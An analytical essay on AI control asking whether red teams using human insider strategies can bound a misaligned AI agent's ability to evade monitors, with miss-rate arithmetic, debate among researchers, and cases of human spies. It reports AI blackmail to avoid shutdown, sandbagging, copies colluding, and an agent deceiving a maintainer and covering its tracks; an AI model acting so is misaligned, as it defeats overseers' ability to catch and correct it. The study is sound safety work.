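# Human spies and saboteurs as a guide to what misaligned AI models might try under monitoring

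## What the question asks and how a bound would work

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files or sending messages, with little human direction. Many companies now let agents work inside their own systems. In a typical task, an agent fixes a bug in a payment program by reading the company's code, changing a dozen files and submitting the result. For this it needs much the same permissions as an employee. To monitor the agent, a second program, often another AI model, reads the log of its actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and flags anything that looks harmful for a person to check.

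The monitor guards against both mistakes and deliberate sabotage by the agent. For example, an agent repairing the payment program might also leave a hidden flaw in it. The company can't use past cases to learn how likely the monitor is to detect such sabotage, because its agent may never have tried it. Instead, human testers play the agent's part. They devise covert attacks, carry them out in a copy of the system and count how many go undetected. The miss rate is the share of harmful attempts that monitoring fails to flag. If it is low, the testers infer that the monitor would also catch a hostile model. Researchers disagree about how strongly a low miss rate supports that conclusion.

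A red team is a group of people or programs that play the attacker in order to test a defence. The name comes from military exercises. The red team's attacks serve as a proxy for the attacks that the model itself would make. The practice belongs to AI control, the work of keeping AI systems safe to use even if they are misaligned. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment a little more broadly, as any propensity of an AI to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment researchers try to remove that propensity, while control researchers assume that the attempt may have failed and study what the model could then do without being caught or stopped.

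The word "insider" comes from the protection of banks, offices and government agencies against their own staff. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), in *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, define an insider as someone who has or had authorized access to an organization's critical assets. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, also includes a person's understanding of how the organization works. Both definitions were written about humans. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer, in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, describe an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access, and note that the definition works for AIs if "entity" replaces "person". Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, also extend the concept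 to AI, by reducing insider risk to two elements, authorized access and a harmful action. They point out that most US policies still refer to "a person" or "personnel", which leaves models outside the programs meant to catch insiders. Some practitioners already count AI agents as insiders, including Rex Booth, a security executive in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, although CISA's own guide does not explicitly do so.

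Most of these definitions also cover accidents, since an employee who loses a laptop can do as much harm as a thief. For the question of human-made tests, deliberate attempts matter most because a scheming model might adapt to the monitor, which accidents don't do. A model is scheming if it hides misaligned goals and acts on them when it expects not to be caught.

### Why testers start from human attacks

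Organizations defending against human insiders have a long record to study. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where Gardner and colleagues work, has collected over 3,000 insider incidents since 2001, all of which led to a court convicting the perpetrator or finding them liable. No comparable record exists for AI models. When Martin and Mercer looked for real AI insiders in 2025, they found few public examples and mentioned only one, a robot that "kidnapped" twelve other robots.

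The record has grown since then. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations and command-line sessions that users had posted on X. They found 698 incidents of what they call scheming-related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. None was catastrophic, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold. These incidents are real events, which is a great advantage over laboratory findings, but the count includes disobedience without any concealment. An incident could also enter the collection only if a user noticed something odd and posted it, so the collection misses the unnoticed attempts that would be most useful for testing monitoring. The most striking case came in July 2026, when a model that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging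 Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

Researchers can also collect attacks by placing a model in a staged situation and recording what it does. They do this often, but the results have well-known weaknesses, several of which Shaffer Shane and colleagues list. The model may recognise the test and behave well until it ends. The set-up may be so artificial, or push the model so hard towards misconduct, that the behaviour is weak evidence about ordinary use. Pistillo and colleagues, who think the risk serious, also caution that misbehaviour in a controlled adversarial setting does not entail misbehaviour in deployment. And a model that behaves well throughout supplies no attacks with which to test a monitor. Testers rely on people mainly because people can supply attacks on demand, however well or badly they stand in for a model.

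### Four things "bound" could mean

The human repertoire is the set of covert strategies that people have used or that human testers can devise. Trust in human-made tests depends on the idea that this repertoire sets a bound on what a misaligned model could do. That idea can be interpreted in at least four ways, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same thing.

It could be a claim that a model will use only the kinds of strategy that humans have used before. Its plausibility depends mostly on how broad the categories are. Gardner and colleagues sort their cases under a handful of headings, including theft of intellectual property, sabotage of computer systems, fraud and espionage. Pistillo and colleagues easily fit the conduct of models in experiments under similar headings. Secretly reporting a user to outsiders counts as a leak, tampering with a task as sabotage, and a model's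 attempt to copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as unauthorized disclosure or theft, even though no human spy has ever smuggled out a working copy of their own mind. Fitting a model's conduct under headings this broad is easy, and is little evidence of whether a monitor would notice it.

A bound on skill would mean that no model carries out a strategy better than the best human tester. Skill matters, but it only loosely predicts what a monitor catches. An elaborate attack can leave more steps in the log than a simple one, and a crude act may get past the monitor because it looks like an ordinary mistake. Booth makes a similar point about people in the SecureWorld article, saying that when somebody acts with legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a simple mistake or a stolen account.

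Some arguments are about frequency. Human insiders use some strategies often and others hardly ever, and a test set usually has its own mix of strategies. If a model favoured a strategy that is rare among people, a test set built in human proportions would contain few examples of it, and the average miss rate would be measured on a different mix of attacks from the model's.

A bound could also be defined by difficulty of detection, so that human strategies bound a model's if nothing the model could do is harder to catch than the hardest-to-catch human strategy tested. This is the reading that matters for safety, because a monitor fails when it misses an attempt, and novelty, skill and frequency matter only so far as they lead to misses. A familiar strategy that the monitor misses can do far more damage than a new one that it catches at once.

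### The condition stated exactly

Let H be the set of strategies that the testers have tried and M the set of strategies that the model could carry out. For any strategy s, let m(s) be the chance that the monitor misses it. Then H bounds M if

for every s in M there is some h in H with m(h) ≥ m(s).

The hardest-to-catch h can be used in every comparison, so the condition is that the largest miss chance in M must be no greater than the largest in H. Treating clumsy and expert versions of the same trick as different strategies, each with its own miss chance m, accounts for skill.

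The bound can hold even if M does not lie inside H. Suppose the monitor misses the testers' hardest strategy 4% of the time, and the model invents a new one that the monitor misses 1% of the time. The bound still holds, so showing that models invent their own strategies is not enough to refute it. A large overlap between M and H is also not enough to establish it. If the model has a thousand strategies, the testers have tried 999 of them, and the monitor misses the remaining one 60% of the time, the bound fails unless the monitor misses some tested strategy at least as often.

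A bound can also hold without being reassuring. If the testers find an attack that the monitor misses 80% of the time, that attack is probably at least as hard to catch as most of what a model would try, but it also shows that the monitor is poor. The result is reassuring only if the bound holds and m is low for the hardest strategy in H.

Improving a monitor against a fixed list of attacks can make that list a worse guide to attacks that are not on it, because m, the miss rate for the hardest tested attack, depends on the monitor. Suppose a monitor misses the hardest tested attack 20% of the time and an untested one 10% of the time. The bound holds. Engineers then adjust the monitor until it misses no tested attack more than 2% of the time, but it still misses the untested attack 10% of the time. The company is safer than before, but the bound no longer holds, because a model could use an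 attack that the monitor misses more than 2% of the time.

### What a clean test result is worth

Testers cannot observe the miss rate m directly, so they run attacks and count misses, hoping for none. Even if they find none, m may be above zero, but a simple rule from medicine gives an approximate upper limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single death. It explains that if an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

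If the true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no misses in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, this gives the rule p ≈ 3/n. For 100 tests without a miss, the limit is about 3%, or 2.95% without the approximation.

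This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the test attacks are independent. A hundred attacks that are small variations on ten ideas provide less information than a hundred separate ideas. The second is that the model's attempts come from the same mixture of strategies as the tests. Otherwise the 3% doesn't apply to the model, just as a surgeon's clean record with healthy patients is weak evidence of how frail ones would do.

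Now let the second assumption fail in part. Suppose that 10% of the model's attempts fall outside the human repertoire and that the monitor misses half of those. Both figures are invented for illustration. Taking the 3% limit for the attempts that do resemble the tests, the overall miss rate is

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 50% = 2.7% + 5% = 7.7%.

That is more than two and a half times what the tests seemed to promise, and most of it comes from the small share of attempts that nobody tested. The natural response is to run more tests. If they are of the same kind as before, and all of them come out clean, this is what happens:

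| Tests with no misses | Limit for tested kinds | Their part of the total | Part from untested kinds | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2.7% | 5% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.27% | 5% | 5.27% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.027% | 5% | 5.03% |

A hundredfold increase in effort removes nearly all of the first term but doesn't change the second. To shrink the second, testers have to widen the repertoire to cover more of the model's attempts, or engineers have to build a monitor that is better at catching unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar attempts don't undermine the estimate when they are easy to catch. If the monitor missed only 2% of the unfamiliar tenth, the overall rate would be 2.9%, slightly below the figure from the tests, and the bound would hold.

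Nobody has measured these two quantities for a real misaligned model, but there is evidence that testing before release leaves gaps. Sheahan (2026), writing from inside OpenAI in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, says that laboratory testing has limits and that some failures appear only once a model meets the full range of real use. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a concrete case. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had not caught. It paused access and built new evaluations based on what it had found. Those evaluations tested the model's behaviour, whereas a red team's attacks test the monitor, so the case does not measure either quantity. It does show that untested kinds of failure occur in practice, and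 that a developer expanded its tests only after seeing them.

The arithmetic so far also assumes that the model's choice of strategy is fixed, which favors the testers. A scheming model that could work out which attempts the monitor tends to miss would make more of those. If all of its attempts came from the unfamiliar tenth, the overall rate in the example would be 50%. Even within the human repertoire, an average can hide a weak spot. Suppose the hundred clean tests consist of twenty strategies tried five times each. The 3% limit holds for the mixture, but each strategy has only five tests without a miss, for which the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45%. Lowering the limit to 3% for every strategy would take a hundred clean tests of each, or two thousand in total.

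## Three answers and the case for each

People give three main answers to the question of how well human insiders stand in for misaligned models. Some say human insiders are a workable model, because an agent with an employee's access creates the same kind of risk as an employee. Others say human strategies are only the minimum to expect, because a capable model could copy a human insider and might also do things no human could. A third group says the comparison is misleading, because a spy has lasting motives and a model may have none. Some authors hold parts of more than one answer.

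### Human insiders as a workable model

The case for the insider comparison rests on a model's position in an organization, whatever goes on inside the model. Graves (2026), a scholar of intelligence at The Citadel, grants in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that models do not betray anyone for money or ideology. But once an organization gives a model tasks, access and discretion, the model occupies what Graves calls an "insider-like position". The organization has to decide whether to trust the model even though it can't easily see how the model reaches its decisions, a problem counterintelligence officers have long had with people.

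Graves compares models with three spies. Robert Hanssen worked in counterintelligence at the FBI while spying for Moscow, and Aldrich Ames passed lie-detector tests at the CIA while living far beyond his visible means. Graves concludes from both cases that a trusted person who understands the checks can influence what they show. The closest parallel is Kim Philby, who headed the anti-Soviet section of MI6, the British intelligence service, while spying for the Soviets. He helped decide what the information Britain stole and intercepted meant. A model that selects and summarises reports for intelligence analysts would be in a similar position, and could do great harm without stealing anything. This use may be close, since the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI co-workers would help draft key judgments within a couple of years.

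The comparison with insiders doesn't cover every failure. Graves calls it a problem of accuracy when a model invents a fact, and a problem of cybersecurity when an outsider breaks into the model through a software flaw. The comparison applies once a system has trusted access, some discretion and enough influence to change what the institution believes.

Pistillo and colleagues give the most compact version of the argument. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. Their first premise is that agencies already give models an insider's access. The US military's platform for generative AI has over 1.3 million users, and models run on classified networks. Their second premise is that models in experiments have acted against the wishes of the organization they were working for. They conclude that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people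 pose. This conclusion depends on the US government's definition of insider risk, which covers harm that a person does "wittingly or unwittingly". If the definition doesn't require intent, models can't be excluded on the grounds that they may have none. Pistillo and colleagues add that the risk from models may even be higher than from people, since insider programs don't yet cover models.

The word "functionally" limits what this argument can establish about testing. Pistillo and colleagues compare the harm that misused access can cause, such as a leak or an act of sabotage, but two insiders who do the same harm can differ greatly in how easily a monitor notices them. Suppose an employee copies a customer database in small pieces over a year, and an agent copies the same database during one task, among thousands of legitimate file reads. The company loses the same data both times, but the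 monitor's chance of missing the theft may be quite different, and the bound depends on that chance. For testing, the memo proposes provoking the models themselves in the settings where they will work, instead of relying on evidence from human stand-ins.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, go into more detail than either Graves or Pistillo and colleagues. Martin once headed the British government body that advises on protective security, and Mercer is a researcher at The Alan Turing Institute. They take five characteristics that vary among known human insiders and ask whether each also makes sense for an AI.

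| Characteristic | In a human insider | In an AI insider |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | How far the person knowingly does something illicit and harmful | May come from instructions, from a goal that implicitly requires deception, or from behaviour that nobody designed |
| External influence | The person acts alone, or an outsider such as a foreign state directs, manipulates or coerces them | An outsider may manipulate or direct the system |
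| Covertness | How far the person conceals the acts | Speed, command of large amounts of information and sheer strangeness may make the acts harder to detect |
| Timing | The urge to do harm arises before or, in most known cases, after joining | The tendency may exist before deployment, or arise later from new data or gradual changes to the prompts |
| Access | The person starts with legitimate access and typically gains more | Access is usually wider from the start, and the system might persuade a manager to extend it |

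Martin and Mercer offer the list as a source of hypotheses. They point out that biologists learned over a century ago to be cautious about ascribing human traits to animals, but also learned that some animals have traits once thought uniquely human. The right kind of comparison can therefore guide research even if the underlying mechanisms are very different. For instance, the row on timing suggests that a company that checks a model only before deployment will miss whatever goes wrong afterwards. Martin and Mercer also admit that the characteristics are not independent, because covertness implies some deception and deception implies some intent. This matters more than they acknowledge, because if intent doesn't carry over from people to models, covertness may not fully carry over either, and covert attempts are the ones that red teams imitate.

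Some supporters of the insider comparison avoid the question of intent. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, wants companies to treat models as insider risks, though not because they are "necessarily malicious". He argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that any sufficiently capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), Google DeepMind's security plan similarly assumes that a powerful agent could be misaligned and try to evade oversight, although the company says that truly dangerous autonomous agents don't exist yet. This assumption is a precaution, like a bank guarding against theft by its cashiers without believing that most of them steal.

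*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes furthest, calling the analogy with human insiders "precise". In this account, the most dangerous human insiders are people who have sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of their organization's goals. They seem loyal, pass audits and do valuable work until an unusual situation reveals the difference. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect a misaligned agent of this kind. But that follows from its definition, which includes only agents that behave correctly under evaluation. Whether real misaligned models are that consistent is an empirical question. The claim about people is also debatable, since Hanssen and Ames both knew they were working against their employers.

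If the insider comparison is right, the harm that models do should fall mostly into familiar categories and depend heavily on the access they have. Measures against human insiders should also work on models after some adaptation, and attacks devised by people should test roughly the right things. It doesn't follow that human strategies are the limit of what models can do, and none of these papers says so. Martin and Mercer expect models to exceed human insiders in some respects, warning that they could be faster, cheaper and more effective, and that a model's training data may include every known insider case in history. To conclude from the comparison that tests bound what models can do, a tester must also assume that no model could do anything harder to catch than the hardest human strategy.

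### Human strategies as a minimum

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that did much of the early work on AI control, rejects that premise. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who leads the organization, bases the argument on a distinction between two kinds of security work.

Security against outsiders relies mainly on fixed, automatic limits. For example, nothing a Facebook user types into a new post will make the software show them a stranger's private messages. Facebook has far too many users for staff to review what each one does, but it can use automatic limits because users need only a few narrow kinds of access. Its engineers need much more access to write the code and administer the machines, so the company has to rely on people checking each other's work. This is harder to automate, but there are fewer engineers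 than users, and an engineer who is caught can't keep trying new ways around the checks, because the company can fire them or have them arrested.

Shlegeris argues that AI agents combine the hard parts of both problems. They need broad access to do an engineer's job, so fixed limits won't be enough. They may also outnumber the staff who check them, as Facebook's users do. Shlegeris reports that security staff at AI companies often picture agents as outsiders working inside small, locked-down systems, but thinks this is unrealistic if the agents are to be useful.

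This argument depends on how much access agents need, which Shlegeris is unsure about. Several commenters on the post doubted the argument. One expected companies to get at least 80% of the benefit from no more than 20% of the access. Another noted that an AI doesn't get bored, so a company could make it ask permission a thousand times in a row, which would drive a human employee to quit. If companies did restrict their agents that tightly, the agents would resemble outsiders more than insiders, and attacks modelled on trusted employees would partly test for the wrong thing. One reply was that companies have a commercial incentive to give agents broader access, because an agent that does a whole job is cheaper and easier to run than a chain of restricted ones.

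Later that year, Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compared two threats to an AI company. Spies are employees who secretly work together to steal a model, misuse it or build a hidden loyalty into it. Schemers are models that try to copy themselves out of the company, use themselves for their own ends or pass their goals on to their successors. The comparison is of how hard it would be to prevent the harm from each threat, assuming the threat is present.

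Redwood Research finds that human spies and AI models each have some advantages, but it regards human strategies as too low a standard because of two differences. The more important is collusion. It is very unlikely that even a tenth of a company's employees are spies, so a randomly chosen colleague is usually an honest reviewer. Even if a tenth were spies, the chance that two randomly chosen reviewers are both spies would be about 1%. If one copy of a model is scheming, the other copies may well be scheming too, so using more of them as reviewers adds little protection. The other difference is uncertainty about ability. Spies are human, so the company has a fair idea of what they can do. A model might have superhuman abilities that it has concealed by deliberately doing badly in tests, and the company can't easily plan for an attack that depends on an ability it doesn't know about.

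If the model can do everything the testers did, and do it equally well, then the testers' set of strategies H lies inside the model's set M. With m again the chance of a miss,

the largest m in M ≥ the largest m in H.

Testing gives a minimum for the monitor's worst-case miss rate, not a maximum. If the monitor misses the testers' best attack 20% of the time, the model has at least one strategy that the monitor misses at least 20% of the time, and it may have others that it misses more often. A bad test result is therefore firm evidence of a problem, but a clean result only gives a minimum close to zero, which is almost no evidence about the worst the model could do.

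Even the minimum isn't guaranteed, because it holds only for attacks that testers carry out with the model's own access and means. Redwood Research lists several things that human spies can do and models mostly can't, such as planning attacks outside work and handling hardware. If the testers' hardest attack needed a week of private preparation, and the model has no private time, the result could overstate the danger.

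Redwood Research also estimates how likely each threat is to appear before AI makes human workers obsolete. It gives about 80% for spies, because it expects foreign governments to try to steal the technology, and about 25% for deceptive alignment, in which a model (a schemer) behaves well in training while holding other goals. It marks both figures with a question mark. On these numbers, spies are 3.2 times as likely as schemers, so schemers are the greater expected danger only if they would do more than 3.2 times as much harm. Redwood Research doesn't estimate that ratio, but it judges schemers the more serious concern if they are present. It says that protection against spies "won't suffice" against schemers, although companies can extend many of the same measures.

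In 2025, Redwood Research, which works on containing hostile models, put the chance of deceptive alignment at 25%. That is closer to the view of the insider comparison's critics than Redwood's warnings might suggest. Redwood differs from them mainly in thinking that a one-in-four chance justifies preparing for the worst.

### Models without lasting motives

The third answer is that talk of AI spies and saboteurs creates false expectations about how models will behave, because models lack the lasting motives that human insiders usually have. An employee who sells secrets to pay off a debt, for example, will still have the debt next week, and investigators can use that to predict what the employee is likely to do.

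Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case in *Lessons from a Chimp*. Working at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, they compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has several of the same weaknesses, including a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and descriptions that assume the subject has beliefs and desires.

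An example from Summerfield and colleagues shows how much a cover story can affect the way readers interpret a result. If researchers tell a model to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut itself down, and the model wavers between the two, readers may conclude that it is resisting shutdown. If researchers tell a model to recommend dessert A but mention that dessert B is better, and the model wavers between the desserts, the result has the same form, but nobody would find it alarming. Summerfield and colleagues also criticize a study of "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. They object that the researchers had told the model to give wrong answers, so the result can't distinguish strategic deception from following instructions.

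Their deeper objection is that a developer can prompt the same model to play many characters, so it may not make sense to ask what the model itself wants. They compare the model to an accomplished actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show what the actor believes or how the actor will behave at home. By this reasoning, sabotaging a company in a staged scenario shows that a model can play a saboteur, but it is little evidence of what the model will do in another setting. Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that models could scheme, and they accept some of the evidence of misbehaviour. For example, they agree that OpenAI's o3 hacked a chess game in one study, because it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But they argue that the existing research can't support strong claims either way.

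The best-known experiment fits this account quite well. In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email. Claude learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a text in which Anthropic described such behaviour as that of a trusted employee who turns against the company. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. Anthropic has since proposed an explanation that doesn't involve a grudge. Graves reports it as saying that the model had been trained on decades of fiction about computers that resist being switched off, and reproduced a familiar plot. Anthropic also reported in May 2026 that a later model,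 Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never resorted to blackmail, which suggests that developers can remove a motive by retraining a model, as employers cannot do with their staff.

*SchemeArena* (2026), a more systematic study, also supports the view that the motive comes from the prompt and disappears with it. It separately varied the pressure on the agent and whether the agent's instructions included an explicit long-term goal. The goal had by far the larger effect. With one, the four models tested schemed in about 74% to 81% of cases, much more often than without one. The study concludes that current agents often need such a goal in their instructions before they scheme reliably. This is less comforting in practice, because companies routinely give agents long-term goals, and a motive that lasts only as long as the prompt can still last for an agent's whole job.

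Martin and Mercer give more arguments against their own comparison. In one of their cases, a model traded shares on an insider tip and then hid its reasons from its manager. Most people would infer from the manager's known disapproval that they shouldn't make the trade, but Martin and Mercer think a language model may not draw that inference. They call such models "bullshitters rather than outright liars", because the models neither know nor care whether what they say is true. They also argue that misleading answers don't show deceitful intent, since models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. This last argument is weak, because to hide something from a monitor, a system only has to choose actions partly by whether the monitor will notice them, and it could do that without being conscious of anything.

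A further argument concerns consistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and a model whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and safety questions. In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more consistent than small ones on easy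 questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more consistent and sometimes less. They predict that future AIs will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

One limitation for monitoring is that the measure compares separate attempts at the same task, so it doesn't show whether any single attempt was well organized. Suppose a model works honestly in 99 runs and carries out careful, patient sabotage in the hundredth. Its behaviour varies a great deal between runs, but the hundredth run is what a company fears. The frontier models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, also date from 2025, and far more capable ones have replaced them.

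Evidence from ordinary use is more direct. Google DeepMind examined a million coding-agent tasks and used the findings to build a live monitor for one of its agents. According to Axios, the company said that most incidents flagged so far came from agents misunderstanding their instructions or pursuing a goal too aggressively, rather than from deliberate opposition. Critics of the insider comparison would expect this. But these incidents would not include a successful covert attempt, because nobody would have flagged it.

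If these critics are right, a model's misconduct should change sharply with the wording of its instructions, and it should rarely continue an attempt from one task to the next. Most of the harm should look like blunders or overeagerness. People who play a determined saboteur would then be testing for the wrong kind of event. Their attacks might be harder to catch than anything the model does, since people consistently hide their tracks. Or the attacks might be irrelevant to an agent that deletes a database in plain view.

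### Whether a monitor needs to know the motive

Defenders of the insider comparison reply that monitoring is concerned with what an agent does, whatever its reasons. If an agent leaves a hidden flaw in a payment program, customers lose money whether the agent was scheming, playing a part or completing a story from its training data. Even an agent that is only playing a saboteur changes real files when it acts on a live system.

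Summerfield and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that a model capable of harm poses a risk even if it has no tendency to do harm, but they consider that risk to be of "a different order", because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That reason applies only if the model complies fully, and an incident at their own institute, AISI, a year later showed that some models don't. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models that had access to the open internet. Agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19 actions that investigators catalogued. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer,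 and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI explains the deception as a by-product of pursuing a difficult task. The staff had not specifically forbidden deception because they had not thought it necessary with models trained to behave well. A compliant model is therefore safe only to the extent that people foresee what they need to forbid.

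Both sides can find support in this incident. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood it was dealing with the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, so the comparison with an actor may still apply. Most of the runs went as intended, so the behaviour varied widely between runs, as Hägele and colleagues would expect. Within one run, though, an agent kept up a deceptive effort over many steps. The person who refused the code only had to notice that it was malicious, which didn't require settling any of this.

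The neuroscientist Anil Seth draws a different lesson from such incidents. Seth, quoted in *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026), says that human-sounding language makes the challenge of control even harder, and that the agents in a case involving Anthropic were only doing what people had told them to do. Ahmed, an editor at *Fortune*, adds that the language suits AI companies, because the public will blame them less if it thinks of agents as independent culprits. These are good reasons to choose words carefully and to ask who is responsible. They don't affect the reply about monitoring, since an agent that follows careless instructions can do as much damage as one that disobeys.

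Motive matters when a company interprets test results, because it affects which strategies a model will choose. In the earlier invented example, the overall miss rate rose from 7.7% to 50% once the model used only unfamiliar strategies. If a model has no lasting aims and its misconduct depends on the task and the prompt, the average miss rate is a reasonable guide, as long as the tests include the right mix of strategies. But a scheming model can learn what the monitor overlooks, so the company has to plan for the strategy the monitor is most likely to miss.

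The AISI incident suggests that these two kinds of model aren't sharply distinct. The agent had no known aim beyond its task, but it kept trying new routes when earlier ones failed. By doing this, a persistent agent could find a monitor's weak spot within a single task, and a company might suffer the same harm as from a scheming model even if the agent had no lasting motive.

### The facts on which the answers depend

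Much of the disagreement would disappear if people knew more about a few factual questions. The first is what human insiders have done and how hard their most successful methods were to catch. If the known cases are mostly crude, or if the best spies are missing from the record because nobody caught them, then testers who learn from it start with a poor sample, and even people who think the insider comparison is sound would have less evidence to use.

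Another question is whether models under pressure fall back on human methods or find their own. Human methods would fit the insider comparison, but they would also fit the idea that models play roles, since Summerfield and colleagues expect models to copy the schemes described in their training data. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the prompt and the story while keeping the agent's access the same. The behavior should persist only if it comes from a motive like a spy's. New methods would support Redwood Research's position if the monitor often missed them, but the bound would still hold if it caught them easily.

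The answers also depend on what models can do with the access they have. Redwood Research's position holds only if models match people at most of the covert strategies that matter and exceed them at some. If models are much worse than people at the strategies that are hardest to catch, tests by skilled humans could be stricter than necessary.

The most direct evidence would come from running human and model attacks against the same monitor and comparing the miss rates. If the monitor missed the human attacks at least as often, that would support testing with people, whatever the explanation. If it missed the models' attacks more often, a low miss rate on human tests would not show that the monitor could catch models. Finally, some methods of catching human insiders depend on what a person does with their access, and others on signs of motive such as debt or resentment. If models have no lasting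 motives, only the methods based on access and conduct should work on them.

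## What the record of human spies and saboteurs contains and leaves out

Governments seldom publish much about the spies they find in their own ranks, but after a few of the worst cases American officials carried out long inquiries and released at least part of the results. Three of these inquiries concern employees of the FBI, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which analyses foreign armed forces for the Pentagon. They show in unusual detail what a trusted employee can do undetected, and for how long.

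### Three spies in American intelligence

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career working against Soviet intelligence. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) traces his spying from November 1979 to his arrest in February 2001, two months before he was due to retire. He spied in three periods, 1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001, for a total of only about nine of those 21 years. He gave Moscow thousands of pages of secret documents and the identities of dozens of American sources, at least three of whom the Soviets executed.

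Hanssen got much of what he sold through his jobs. In the 1980s he worked in a unit that knew about the FBI's most sensitive Soviet sources. Later, on loan to the State Department, he had few duties, no supervision, and a computer connected to the FBI's case files. He made thousands of searches for secrets unrelated to his job, and he regularly looked up his own name and address to see whether the FBI suspected him. The system could log these searches, but the FBI reviewed the logs only if someone had already made an allegation.

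Hanssen gave the FBI plenty of warning signs. He once broke into his colleagues' computers, then escaped blame by reporting the break-in as a security flaw he had discovered. When specialists found password-breaking software on his own machine, he told them he had needed it to connect a printer. His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, heard in 1990 about $5,000 in unexplained cash and told a supervisor, who did nothing. The FBI never gave Hanssen a lie-detector test. It knew by the 1990s that there was a damaging spy, but spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. It identified Hanssen only in late 2000, after receiving information that pointed to him.

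The inquiry concluded that Hanssen was no "master spy". He put some of the KGB's cash in a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. In 1993 he walked up to a Russian officer in a garage and introduced himself as an FBI agent who had already spied for Moscow. The Russians protested to Washington and the FBI investigated, but it didn't find him. The FBI hardly monitored Hanssen, so the 21 years he went uncaught are evidence of its weak security at least as much as of his skill.

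Aldrich Ames did comparable damage in less time. In September 1983 the CIA put him in charge of a branch that checked whether its Soviet sources were genuine and secure, which gave him access to CIA operations involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), he spied from April 1985 until his arrest in February 1994. He admitted betraying virtually every Soviet source he knew of, and Moscow paid him about $2.5 million.

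Ames had a long history of drinking and carelessness before he got that job. He had left a briefcase of classified papers on the New York subway, and in Mexico City he was once too drunk to answer the police after a traffic accident. Then, on a salary below $70,000, he paid cash for a $540,000 house and bought a Jaguar. An internal CIA memo from December 1990, reprinted by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, described his unexplained wealth more than three years before his arrest.

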